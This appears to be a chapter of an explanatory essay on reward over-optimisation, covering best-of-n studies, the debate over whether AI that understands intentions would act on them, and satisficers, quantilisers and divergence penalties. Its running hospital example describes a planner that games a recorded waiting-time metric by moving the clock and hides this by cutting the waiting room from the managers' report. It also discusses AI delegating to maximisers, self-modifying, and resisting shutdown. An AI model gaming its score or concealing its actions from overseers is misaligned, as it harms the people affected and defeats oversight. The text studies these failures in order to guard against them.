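How far selection can go before it stops helping depends on the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 8,192 samples, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for training the proxy. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% when the comparisons increase 500-fold. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They recommend letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. For best-of-n, this very roughly means drawing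 more samples only as the data used to train the scorer grows.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern on mathematics problems, comparing scorers that pick among 32, 64 or 128 candidate solutions. With the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the scorer, accuracy on the MATH500 test was 53.0% with 32 candidates, 50.4% with 64 and 51.0% with 128. With a 4-billion-parameter model trained specially to check solutions, it rose from 73.8% to 76.2% and then 79.0%. More search improved accuracy, at least up to 128 candidates, when the scorer could tell right answers from wrong ones among the top candidates.

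In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on simulated robots, where the candidates are short sequences of movements. A simulator predicts what each sequence would do and scores it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator but left the scoring rule unchanged. Over all 60 cases, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still increased the share of runs in which the robot completed its task safely, from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an error-free simulator, the figure was 49.8%.

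On some tasks, results got much worse with more candidates, contrary to the average. When the task was to put down a banana, the share of runs with a safety violation rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with fifty, although the robot finished the task every time. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks to show the effect, and each figure is based on ten runs, so the results show that a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

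The soda result complicates the division between random and systematic error. The simulator's fault in that task was random noise in the predicted positions of objects, and Gao and colleagues' calculation suggests that noise alone should not make results worse. But that calculation applies to noise added directly to the score. In the soda task, the noise is in the positions, and it passes through a scoring rule with thresholds and limits, such as whether the gripper has hold of the object. The resulting error in the score may depend on which movement the robot is considering, and selection can then favour the movements whose scores are most wrong.

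Khattar and colleagues also tested a stricter filter, which discarded every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and kept the highest-scoring of the rest. On the same set of recorded decisions with noisy positions, the number of unsafe movements that passed the filter rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The simulator had predicted that all of these movements would be safe, so no rule that relies only on its predictions could have screened them out.

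## Why understanding the intention may not change the choice

A planner may choose the clock policy even if it can predict that the managers wouldn't want it. A common objection to such cases is that a program clever enough to find the plan would also know that nobody wanted it. A planner that can work out how a new schedule will affect thousands of patients can probably also work out what the managers would think of moving the clock. But even a perfect prediction of their reaction would not change the scores that the selection rule compares, which are 55 for the clock policy and 25 for telephone triage.

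### Knowledge in the model, ranking by the score

Nick Bostrom considers the objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines programmers who give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, the final goal of making us happy. The AI finds that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains would achieve this goal more fully than anything the programmers had in mind. Bostrom grants that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its goal is the one in the code, and it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant only to achieve that goal.

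The managers' intention is a fact about the world, so Karnofsky's program uses it when predicting the outcome of a policy. It predicts that starting the clock late will lower the recorded average by 55 minutes and make the managers angry. The score counts only the recorded average, so the managers' anger matters only if it changes that average.

Understanding the intention sometimes does change the choice. Suppose the managers have a 60% chance of noticing the clock policy, and would cancel it at once if they did, so that it saved nothing. Its expected saving drops to 22 minutes, and a program that maximises expected saving picks telephone triage instead. But suppose a sixth policy moves the clock and also removes the waiting room from the managers' weekly report, which cuts the chance of discovery to 10%. Its expected saving is 49.5 minutes, so the program selects it. Using information about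 what the managers want leads the program to replace a harmful policy they would probably notice with one they would probably miss.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had given much the same answer in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013). Someone asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that the disaster can't have happened, because a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand or too weak to deliver, and nobody built it to be cruel. The wisher has overlooked the possibility that the AI understood the wish but did not have the goal of granting it as meant. For a maximiser, "doesn't care" means only that the ranking makes no use of what the model contains about the speaker's meaning.

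Bensinger argues that if programmers want an AI to pursue what they meant once it can work that out, they have to write this instruction as code for an early program that does not yet understand it. The code must include a test for recognising "what we meant", and any mistake in the test carries over into the mature system. The mature system could work out the right test, but it does not exist when the programmers need to write it. Bensinger also doesn't expect such a mistake to correct itself. When a program predicts badly, its results reveal the error, so feedback can improve its predictions, but it is much harder to set up feedback that rewards correct answers to ethical questions.

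### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that this whole family of scenarios is logically incoherent. The nanny in the title is an AI tasked with maximising human pleasure, and it does so by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore finds it odd to call a system unstoppably intelligent if it also believes that benevolence could involve forcing people into something violently against their will.

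His argument concerns what a superintelligent system would know about its own reasoning, and does not assume that the AI would share human morals. The system would know that its conclusions are sometimes wrong, because its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and limited computing time cuts its searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. The scenario works only if the system carries out the dopamine plan even after its programmers tell it that the plan is one of these wrong conclusions, caused by a design error and in conflict with their intentions.

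Loosemore calls the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Under the doctrine, once the system has reasoned its way to a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, whatever the evidence. It acts as if it were infallible even though its own knowledge includes the fact that it can make mistakes.

In a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore argues that the system is unlikely to ignore inconvenient evidence on this one occasion only. More likely it would have done so throughout its development, and then it could hardly have become superintelligent. If it did get that far, he argues, it would notice the contradiction and recommend its own redesign. The redesign would replace what he calls "Canonical Logical AI", which reasons with explicit statements and maximises a utility function, with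 "swarm relaxation", in which a great many weak constraints act together and no single goal statement determines the result. Loosemore says that nobody has built a logical AI with general human-level ability, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people are all swarm-relaxation systems.

Loosemore also defends a simple safeguard: "checking code" that compares each plan with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had called a similar idea extremely good but warned that an AI with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. He suspects that Yudkowsky assumes efficiency overrides every other directive, and argues that a designer could just as well give efficiency a low priority.

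Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different programs. In Yudkowsky's, approval is part of the score, and a maximiser will raise that part by any available means. Loosemore's program requires approval for every action at the selection step, including any action that would influence the programmers, so it blocks the rewiring. It is weaker against a misleading request, because a program that writes its own descriptions of its plans can look for the wording most likely to win approval. The hospital's managers, for example, might well agree to "more accurate measurement of clinical waiting time".

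### Whether a goal can be mistaken

One reader replied to Loosemore's essay with a schematic example in which programmers write code that maximises benevolence as defined by a predicate called B001, although people mean B002 by benevolence. The AI may discover the difference, but nothing in a program that maximises B001 gives it a reason to switch to B002. Loosemore answered that this merely restated the position he was attacking.

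The opening comment of a LessWrong discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, denies that Yudkowsky and his colleagues believe in the doctrine at all. According to the comment, they think the AI would listen to the protests, revise its beliefs and correctly conclude that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake. The new beliefs would have little effect on its actions because its goal is not to do what the programmers want. Loosemore responded that this was exactly what he had meant by the doctrine. He had coined the phrase for a system that keeps to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that its plan does not fit the goal. He also reported that, at the workshop where he presented the paper, Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he had criticised, readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they had been discussing.

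Another commenter suggested that the real issue was "value infallibility or goal infallibility". An AI can accept that any of its beliefs may be wrong and still have no way to conclude that its goal is wrong. Suppose the nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a set of recorded samples. Arguments about true happiness or human rights have no bearing on brain chemistry, so they give the nanny no reason to think it has misread its goal. If its goal were instead to do whatever its programmers say will make humans happy, it could learn that it had misunderstood their statements, and it would change its behaviour. But no argument would persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead of its programmers.

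Loosemore's argument therefore works only if evidence can count against the goal. If the hospital gives its program the sentence "cut waiting times", the program has to interpret it and could get it wrong. A program that used context to understand every other sentence but took this one literally would indeed be strangely built. If the hospital instead supplies a formula for the recorded average, the program has nothing to interpret, and it makes no reasoning error when it selects the clock policy.

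This also weakens Loosemore's claim that such a system could never become superintelligent. A flaw that affected all of its reasoning would hold it back, but this program's predictions are sound. Its developers might still notice the results and rewrite the score, which is a real safeguard while the program is weak enough for them to catch it. Loosemore conceded in the discussion that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely" would produce the behaviour in the scenarios, but he expected systems that used them to misbehave so constantly during development that they would never learn enough to outwit anyone. That engineering forecast may be right, but it does not show that the design is contradictory.

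Bostrom and Bensinger assume that programmers fix the criterion before the system understands them and that its later understanding never changes the criterion. One participant challenged this by asking "Which AI?", since the stability of a goal depends on the system's architecture. The commenter who had proposed "goal infallibility" replied that programs execute their code, so if an AI can change its mind about what to value, the process it uses to do so is its true, fixed value. The challenger thought this stretched the word "goal" too far, because a program that crashes is also executing its code, and nobody concludes that its goal was to crash.

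The challenger has a point, because every program follows its code, but that code may or may not let the model of V affect the ranking. The standard answer therefore shows only that a system can understand the intention perfectly and still select the clock policy, not that every system would.

### Pointing at a concept the model already has

Bostrom's programmers have to define happiness in a programming language, which ultimately offers only mathematical operations and locations in memory. Developers of language models, by contrast, first train the model to predict large amounts of human text and only then train it to act as an assistant. By then the model has already learned a lot about happiness, honesty and harm, so developers might be able to make V the objective by referring to what the model has learned.

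In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He accepts that they never doubted a superintelligence would understand human values, and that getting an AI to pursue those values is a further problem. Between the two he places "value identification", which they had also called hard. This means producing an explicit function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. An AI's understanding of human values does not provide such a function, because the AI might lie or stay silent when asked.

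Barnett's evidence is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended, even when their literal words allowed something else. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as good as a human's judgement. In 2016, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, he called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which fills Mickey Mouse's cauldron until the room floods, a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

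Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. The complexity of human values matters to his argument because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would help in principle but wouldn't solve the main difficulty. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim he had not made. His point was about having the function, not about whether an AI would pursue it.

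Other participants tried to state the remaining disagreement more precisely. If a language model can judge outcomes, a programmer can write a short line of code that asks the model what is good instead of having to write out human values. A sceptic pointed out that a line of code to phone a random number and ask whoever answers would be just as short. Defenders of Barnett's view thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside the planner could use the planner's own representation of the situation.

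That answers the complaint about context but leaves the question of accuracy. People mostly ask language models about fairly ordinary outcomes. A maximiser that uses the model's verdicts as its score would search far beyond those, and it could over-optimise the verdicts as Gao and colleagues' systems over-optimised their proxy scores. Suppose a judge wrongly approves only one bad policy in a thousand. If the search finds 10,000 bad policies that score above telephone triage, the judge will approve about ten of them, and a maximiser will choose one of those or something that scores higher still.

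Barnett anticipated a demand for better-than-human judgement and called it unreasonable and inconsistent with the standard MIRI's own essays had implied. He may be right about the essays, but human-level accuracy could be more than enough for a planner that compares eight proposals and still be far too low for one that compares a million.

A different reply applies when an AI's goal comes from training rather than from a line of code that a programmer writes. As the model's understanding of the world improves, the intended goal becomes easier to specify in terms of that understanding, but so do unintended goals. Training selects the intended goal only if that goal gains an advantage over the others, which better understanding does not guarantee.

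A year later Barnett restated his main point in terms of behaviour. He argued that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, so the older picture of an AI that pursues a flawed goal rigidly and literally describes them poorly. This claim bears more directly on selection than his original one, because it implies that something about V does affect what these systems choose. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found exceptions in every model they tested, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found models that disavow the shortcuts they take.

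### The 2025 dispute over Bostrom

In 2025 the argument resumed on LessWrong over a single sentence. One writer claimed, against Bostrom, that AIs would probably understand what we mean by our goals before they become superintelligent, and quoted Bostrom's passage about making us happy. Critics pointed out that Bostrom says in the same passage that the AI may understand.

The writer defended the claim by pointing to timing. Bostrom's mature AI understands happiness, but the programmers had to specify its goal much earlier. If they had been able to use a good representation of happiness then, they would have used it, and the goal would not have been so badly wrong. The writer inferred that Bostrom did not expect such a representation to be available in time, and proposed a clearer version of the claim, that developers can now have detailed representations of concepts like happiness when they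 set the objective.

The critics were right about the sentence as first written, but the revised claim identifies something that has changed since 2014. One participant noted, however, that human brains have always contained a good representation of happiness, and that this never helped anyone program a computer. A representation has to be available in time and in a form that developers can connect to the objective. The writer did not claim that this connection was easy to make. They thought naive reinforcement learning against a language model's judgements would "definitely get bad results", but that the problem had gone from seemingly impossible to "merely tricky".

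### From human-like concepts to human-like motivations

In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith asks how much early understanding shapes what a model pursues. The essay is partly a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at the AI developer Anthropic, and he spoke only for himself.

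Yudkowsky and Soares often compare the training of AI with natural selection. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017, which Barnett quotes, observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure for reproduction do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. Carlsmith thinks the comparison fails in an important respect. Natural selection could not have made humans care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept, whereas language models acquire concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training. He grants that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thinks a concept learned this early is more likely to structure the model's motivations.

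His evidence is that fairly basic training has easily produced good behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training. He complains that people who worry about AI often count strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. Still, he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would turn out to be very strange if we understood them. Several different internal criteria could produce the same good behaviour in the cases people have seen.

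Carlsmith's main reason for hope is that a system may not need an exact copy of V. He accepts that an AI that pursued a long-term outcome as hard as possible would need almost exactly the right values, because a small error could leave the world worthless by human standards. He would rather build AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown. Such an AI only has to reject them in the situations it meets, much as an image classifier can be reliable in practice even though specially made pictures fool it. In the hospital, a program that always refused to tamper with the record would reject the clock policy without needing a complete theory of patients' welfare. Carlsmith does not think this makes the approach safe for AI smarter than people. It seems "extremely dangerous" to him to rely on strange motives to keep such systems from seeking power over humans.

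### Connecting the model of V to the choice

The program's understanding of V affects its choice when something connects its model of V to the score or the selection rule. The hospital could change the score so that the program ranks policies by how much it predicts the managers would value each outcome. If the predictions are right, the clock policy scores −10 and telephone triage gets the highest score, 22. Or the hospital could keep the recorded minutes as the score and have the program discard every policy it expects the managers to reject before picking the highest-scoring one left, which is also triage. Training might also produce such a connection without anyone programming it, and a designer could have the system treat its objective as uncertain, so that evidence about V changes the objective.

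In each case, how the program's understanding is connected to its choice matters as much as how good that understanding is. Suppose the program discards the policies that it expects the managers to reject after reading the weekly report. It correctly predicts that they would object to the plain clock policy, which leaves the waiting room in the report, and discards it. It also correctly predicts that they would be pleased with the sixth policy, which removes the waiting room from the report, so it keeps that policy and selects it. To rule that policy out, the program would have to predict instead what the managers would think if they had seen the waiting room themselves.

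## Selection rules that can pass over the highest-scoring policy

The hospital could also leave the score alone and change how the program selects a policy. The program would still find the clock policy and give it a score of 55, but might select a different policy. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which protect patients to very different degrees. Most depend on a number that somebody has to choose.

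### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any policy that reaches a set score. With a threshold of 20 recorded minutes, the evening clinic, telephone triage and the clock policy all qualify. If the program picks one of the three with equal probability, it selects the clock policy one time in three, and the average V is 10 minutes. This is only slightly better than the 9.3 minutes from taking a single manager's suggestion at random.

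The rule guarantees at least 20 recorded minutes but nothing about V. The chance of selecting a harmful policy also depends on how the search happens to divide up the options. If the search returns ten versions of the clock trick that start the clock at slightly different moments, then ten of the twelve acceptable policies are harmful and the chance of selecting one rises to 83%. If the managers raise the threshold above 25, only the clock policy qualifies, so the program must select it.

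Picking among the acceptable policies in proportion to how often managers would suggest them lowers the chance of the clock policy to 3.3% and raises the average V to 18.9. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed what happens to this sort of satisficer as the threshold rises, treating the score as V plus an error that is independent of V. If extreme errors are sufficiently rare and V has no upper limit, the average V of an acceptable policy grows without limit. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of V, the average falls back to the level of ordinary behaviour. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a problem for a satisficer as well as for a maximiser.

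Some people use "satisficer" for a program that maximises a capped score. With a cap of 20, the three qualifying policies tie if their results are certain. But suppose each policy's recorded saving could turn out 10 minutes higher or lower with equal probability. The capped score then averages 15 for the evening clinic, 17.5 for telephone triage and 20 for the clock policy, because even the clock policy's lower result of 45 is well above the cap. The program therefore selects the clock policy. Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a LessWrong post, describes a similar fault in a paperclip-making AI with a bounded utility function. The AI might obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

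Armstrong's own definition is a system that stops seeking improvements once its expected utility reaches a certain level. A reader pointed out a different weakness in this version. With a target of nine paperclips, the system would accept a gamble with a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten. A program that maximised a paperclip count capped at nine would reject the gamble and make nine.

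### Why a satisficer might turn into a maximiser

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer that can modify itself may become a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so on average a maximiser serves a given goal at least as well as a satisficer does. A satisficer may therefore find that the simplest way to reach its threshold is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. If its strategy is complicated and the rewrite is easy, the rewrite may come first. Armstrong concludes that we should assume a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximiser, unless its programming rules out such a rewrite very well.

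One reader objected that a satisficer already on course to reach its threshold would have no reason to change. Another gave a case in which it would. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, but it gets ten if it refuses. The satisficer would accept nine because that meets its target, so its expected prize before the toss is 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect 9, so the satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin lands.

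The example relies on the satisficer making each decision separately. If it chose a whole strategy at the start, it could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting anything, although it would then be acting as a maximiser in that game. The argument shows that a satisficer may accept self-modification, which is weaker than the title's claim that satisficers "want" it. Acceptance can still cause trouble. Suppose the hospital's satisficer can also hand the decision to a maximiser. This option scores 55 because the maximiser would choose the clock policy. Four options now meet the threshold of 20, and two of them end with the clock policy, so the chance of that policy rises from one in three to one in two.

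In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) tried to design a satisficer that would be a poor ally to a maximiser with the same goal and a weak enemy to an agent with the opposite goal. An AI designs the satisficer without knowing what its goal will be, and a second, hypothetical AI can veto the design. The two AIs have opposite preferences about another quantity, v, which the designer does not know. The satisficer must therefore leave v roughly unchanged whatever v is, which amounts to requiring that it have little impact. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, objected that if none of the possible quantities came close to human values, the satisficer could destroy what people value without changing any of them. Armstrong replied that it would have to neutralise humans to do this, which would make almost any v easier for an AI to pursue. Taylor answered with a construction that balances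 gains and losses so that nearly every v keeps its expected level. In the hospital example, such a test would catch the clock policy only if some version of v depended on what happens to people in the waiting room.

The more recent *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies algorithms that make the expected value of some variable equal to a target, rather than at least as high as the target. A target of 20 recorded minutes no longer rewards a score of 55, and the evening clinic meets it exactly. But a lottery that selects the clock policy with probability 36% and otherwise leaves the schedule alone also meets the target, and its average V is −3.6. A designer who uses such a target therefore needs further criteria for choosing among the ways of meeting it.

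### Accepting a policy just above the threshold

In *AI: requirements for pernicious policies*, Armstrong uses "crude measures" to mean methods that work only because of features of the world that nobody has fully specified. Politicians got an atomic bomb by giving scientists money, without understanding the physics, but the same spending twenty years earlier would have failed. The hospital's recorded wait is also a crude measure, because it reflects real waiting only as long as the clock starts when patients arrive, and nobody wrote that condition into the score.

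Armstrong suggested using crude measures without pushing them to extremes. Developers would generate many possible objectives about as complex as human values. For each one, they would use a crude measure, such as the approval of simulated humans, to rate the outcome an AI would bring about by maximising it. Then they would set a threshold near the rating a realistic good outcome should receive, and accept an objective that scored just above it.

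We can apply the same idea to the hospital's policies by having the program select the lowest-scoring policy that meets the threshold. With a threshold of 20 it selects the evening clinic, and with a threshold of 21 to 25 it selects telephone triage. It selects the clock policy only when the threshold exceeds 25, so the rule is safe here if the managers are realistic about how much time an honest reform can save.

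This protection depends on the clock policy's score being extreme, and a milder trick's score would not be. Suppose every patient waits at least 22 minutes and the program finds another policy that starts the clock 22 minutes after arrival. That policy would save 22 recorded minutes, so with a threshold of 21 the program would select it ahead of triage. Armstrong proposed using several measures and accepting only what scores reasonably, but not excessively, on all of them. A milder clock trick might well fail a measure of patient satisfaction, but only if someone had thought to include one.

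### Quantilisers

Taylor's quantiliser fixes the fraction of ordinary behaviour to choose from, rather than a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes the rule as picking a random action from the top n% of some distribution, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. For the hospital, each policy's weight is its share of the managers' suggestions.

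At q = 0.1, the program chooses from the top 10% of suggestions. The clock policy makes up one percentage point of that 10% and telephone triage makes up the other nine, so the program selects the clock policy with probability 10% and triage with probability 90%. At q = 0.01, the clock policy makes up the entire top 1%, so the program is certain to select it.

The rule comes with a guarantee, which takes only a few steps to derive. Let p(a) be the base probability of policy a, and let c(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. A quantiliser gives no policy more than 1/q times its base probability, so its own probability Q(a) is at most p(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all policies gives:

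E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a) = E_p[c]/q

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution of ordinary behaviour. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantiliser does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times as much. The bound holds even if nobody knows which policies are harmful. Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q, because a policy can be selected only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the base distribution.

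In the hospital, the hidden cost of a policy is S − V. For the five policies, in table order, this is 0, 0, 2, 3 and 65 minutes, and it averages 1.37 minutes under ordinary behaviour. The lowest average V that the bound allows is the average S minus 1.37/q.

| q | Chance of the clock policy | Average S | Average V | Lowest V the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 23.5 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
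| 0.15 | 6.7% | 27.0 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 28.0 | 18.8 | 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 31.0 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 55.0 | −10.0 | −82.0 |

Managers who knew the average hidden cost, but not where it lay, would get the best guarantee at q = 0.3. This is close to the best they could do if they knew the full table, which is q = 0.15. A 0.3-quantiliser also makes the same choices as the satisficer that accepts scores of 20 or more and picks in proportion to managers' suggestions. If the satisficer's threshold is raised to 30, however, it has to take the clock policy, while the 0.3-quantiliser selects that policy at most 3.3% of the time, however high it scores.

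*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, restates Taylor's proof that this guarantee is the best available under her assumptions. If a rule gives some policy far more than its base probability, the hidden cost might be concentrated on that policy. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to limit how far any policy's probability can rise above its base level. Under such a limit, a rule achieves the highest S by raising the probabilities of the top-scoring policies to the limit and dropping all other policies, as a quantiliser does.

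The post also identifies assumptions under which other rules are better. If the hidden cost can never exceed some fixed amount, maximising also has a guarantee, because V is at most that amount below S. The largest hidden cost in the hospital is 65 minutes, so the maximiser's guarantee is 55 − 65 = −10, which is too low to be useful. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, even a quantiliser has no guarantee. Ordinary behaviour might be acceptable on average only because rare, hugely beneficial actions offset rare, terrible ones, and a quantiliser could drop the beneficial ones. In that case, only copying the base distribution is safe. The post suggests that this assumption about hidden effects is the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous task, which leaves quantilisers with a narrower role.

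### Where quantilisers fail

*New paper* warns that everything depends on the choice of base distribution. A harmful policy that makes up a share s of ordinary behaviour makes up s/q of a quantiliser's choices, or all of them if s is at least q and no other policy scores higher. If managers suggested the clock trick 10% of the time instead of 1%, a 0.1-quantiliser would always select it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where "trusted" distributions would come from, and how anyone would estimate the expected cost or choose an acceptable level of risk. It also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the recorded average improves at every step from q = 0.15 to q = 0.01, while V falls by 30 minutes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proposed a quantilising agent but left open when such an agent could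 set its own threshold as it interacts with its environment.

Taylor also found that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the hospital chooses a policy every month, and serious harm occurs only if it uses the clock policy three months in a row. Under ordinary behaviour, the probability of this happening in any given three months is one in a million. A 0.1-quantiliser that makes a fresh choice each month raises it to one in a thousand, an increase by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. Quantilising over three-month plans would limit the increase to a factor of 10, but the hospital would need a base distribution over whole plans, which is harder to estimate from experience when the plans are longer.

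A quantiliser could also bypass its selection rule by handing the task to a maximiser. According to MIRI, it will avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under its base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* observes that a quantilising agent has no special reason to preserve its algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. These positions are compatible, because the protection comes entirely from the base distribution. A hospital manager might reasonably suggest buying software that optimises the schedule. If 1% of suggestions were like this and the software would choose the clock policy, a 0.1-quantiliser would delegate to it 10% of the time, in addition to the 10% of the time that it selected the clock policy itself.

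A developer can approximate a quantiliser by collecting demonstrations of a task, ranking them by score and training a system to imitate the top fraction. This works only if there are enough good demonstrations. One of the writers of Forethought's newsletter told a reader that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Developers of language models commonly use a softer way to keep a model close to ordinary behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to earn a high score from a reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is usually b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, where b sets the penalty's strength. The rule that maximises the average score minus this penalty selects each policy with probability proportional to its base share times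 exp(S/b), where S is the policy's score.

| b | Chance of the clock policy | Average S | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 17.8 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 37% | 31.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 95% | 53.3 | −8.5 |

With the KL penalty, no value of b raises the average V above about 11.5, whereas a quantiliser can reach 19.9. The difference comes from the exponential in the KL rule, which gives a policy more probability the higher it scores. If the clock policy saved 110 recorded minutes instead of 55, its chance at b = 20 would rise from 8% to 57%. A quantiliser uses only the ranking, so it treats the clock policy the same whether it scores 55 or 5,500.

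Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score has a heavy tail under the original model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence from that model. Suppose the clock policy saved 5,500 recorded minutes. Raising its probability from 1% to 2% would add about 55 minutes to the average S, at a divergence of only 0.004. When V has a light tail, such a policy barely changes the average V. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", by which they mean that optimisation has gained nothing, not that it has caused a disaster. If instead the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average V grow without limit.

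To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score, and found that a model producing the best example 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 but raise its average score by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore gave little opportunity for the failure in the theorem. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of V, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

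The penalty can also measure the wrong kind of departure. In RLHF it usually compares the two policies' actions in a given situation. *Correlated Proxies* shows that small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward favoured saving money on insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than usual each time looked similar to the original but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends comparing how often each policy reaches each situation. It also replaces KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalises very unusual behaviour more heavily.

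In the glucose simulation, the original policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. The KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, which avoided that collapse but did not improve on the original policy. The χ² penalty on situations and actions together gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. These are median results for the best penalty strength, and finding that strength required the true reward, which a developer would not normally have. On the hospital table, the strength that the theory recommends gives the clock policy an 11% chance of being selected, and the average V is 16.5. The χ² penalty does better than the KL penalty here because, among the policies that keep a nonzero probability, a policy's probability relative to its base share rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially.

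Other designs penalise the size of a policy's impact on the world instead of its distance from ordinary behaviour. Whatever the penalty measures, it matters whether the program then draws a policy at random or takes the one with the highest penalised score. *When to use quantilization* points out that a rule that takes the highest score tends to settle on one fixed action, and that its losses then have no limit. In the hospital, suppose each policy's score is reduced by a fixed weight times the negative logarithm of its base share. With a weight below 11.4, the clock policy has the highest penalised score. Between 11.4 and 17.1, telephone triage does. Between 17.1 and 41.7, the program only reorders appointments, and above 41.7 it leaves the schedule alone. The rule gives the best possible result only within a narrow range of weights, and the managers can't work out that range from the scores.

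Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty of this kind for choosing among a language model's answers in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score and picked the answer with the highest result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates.

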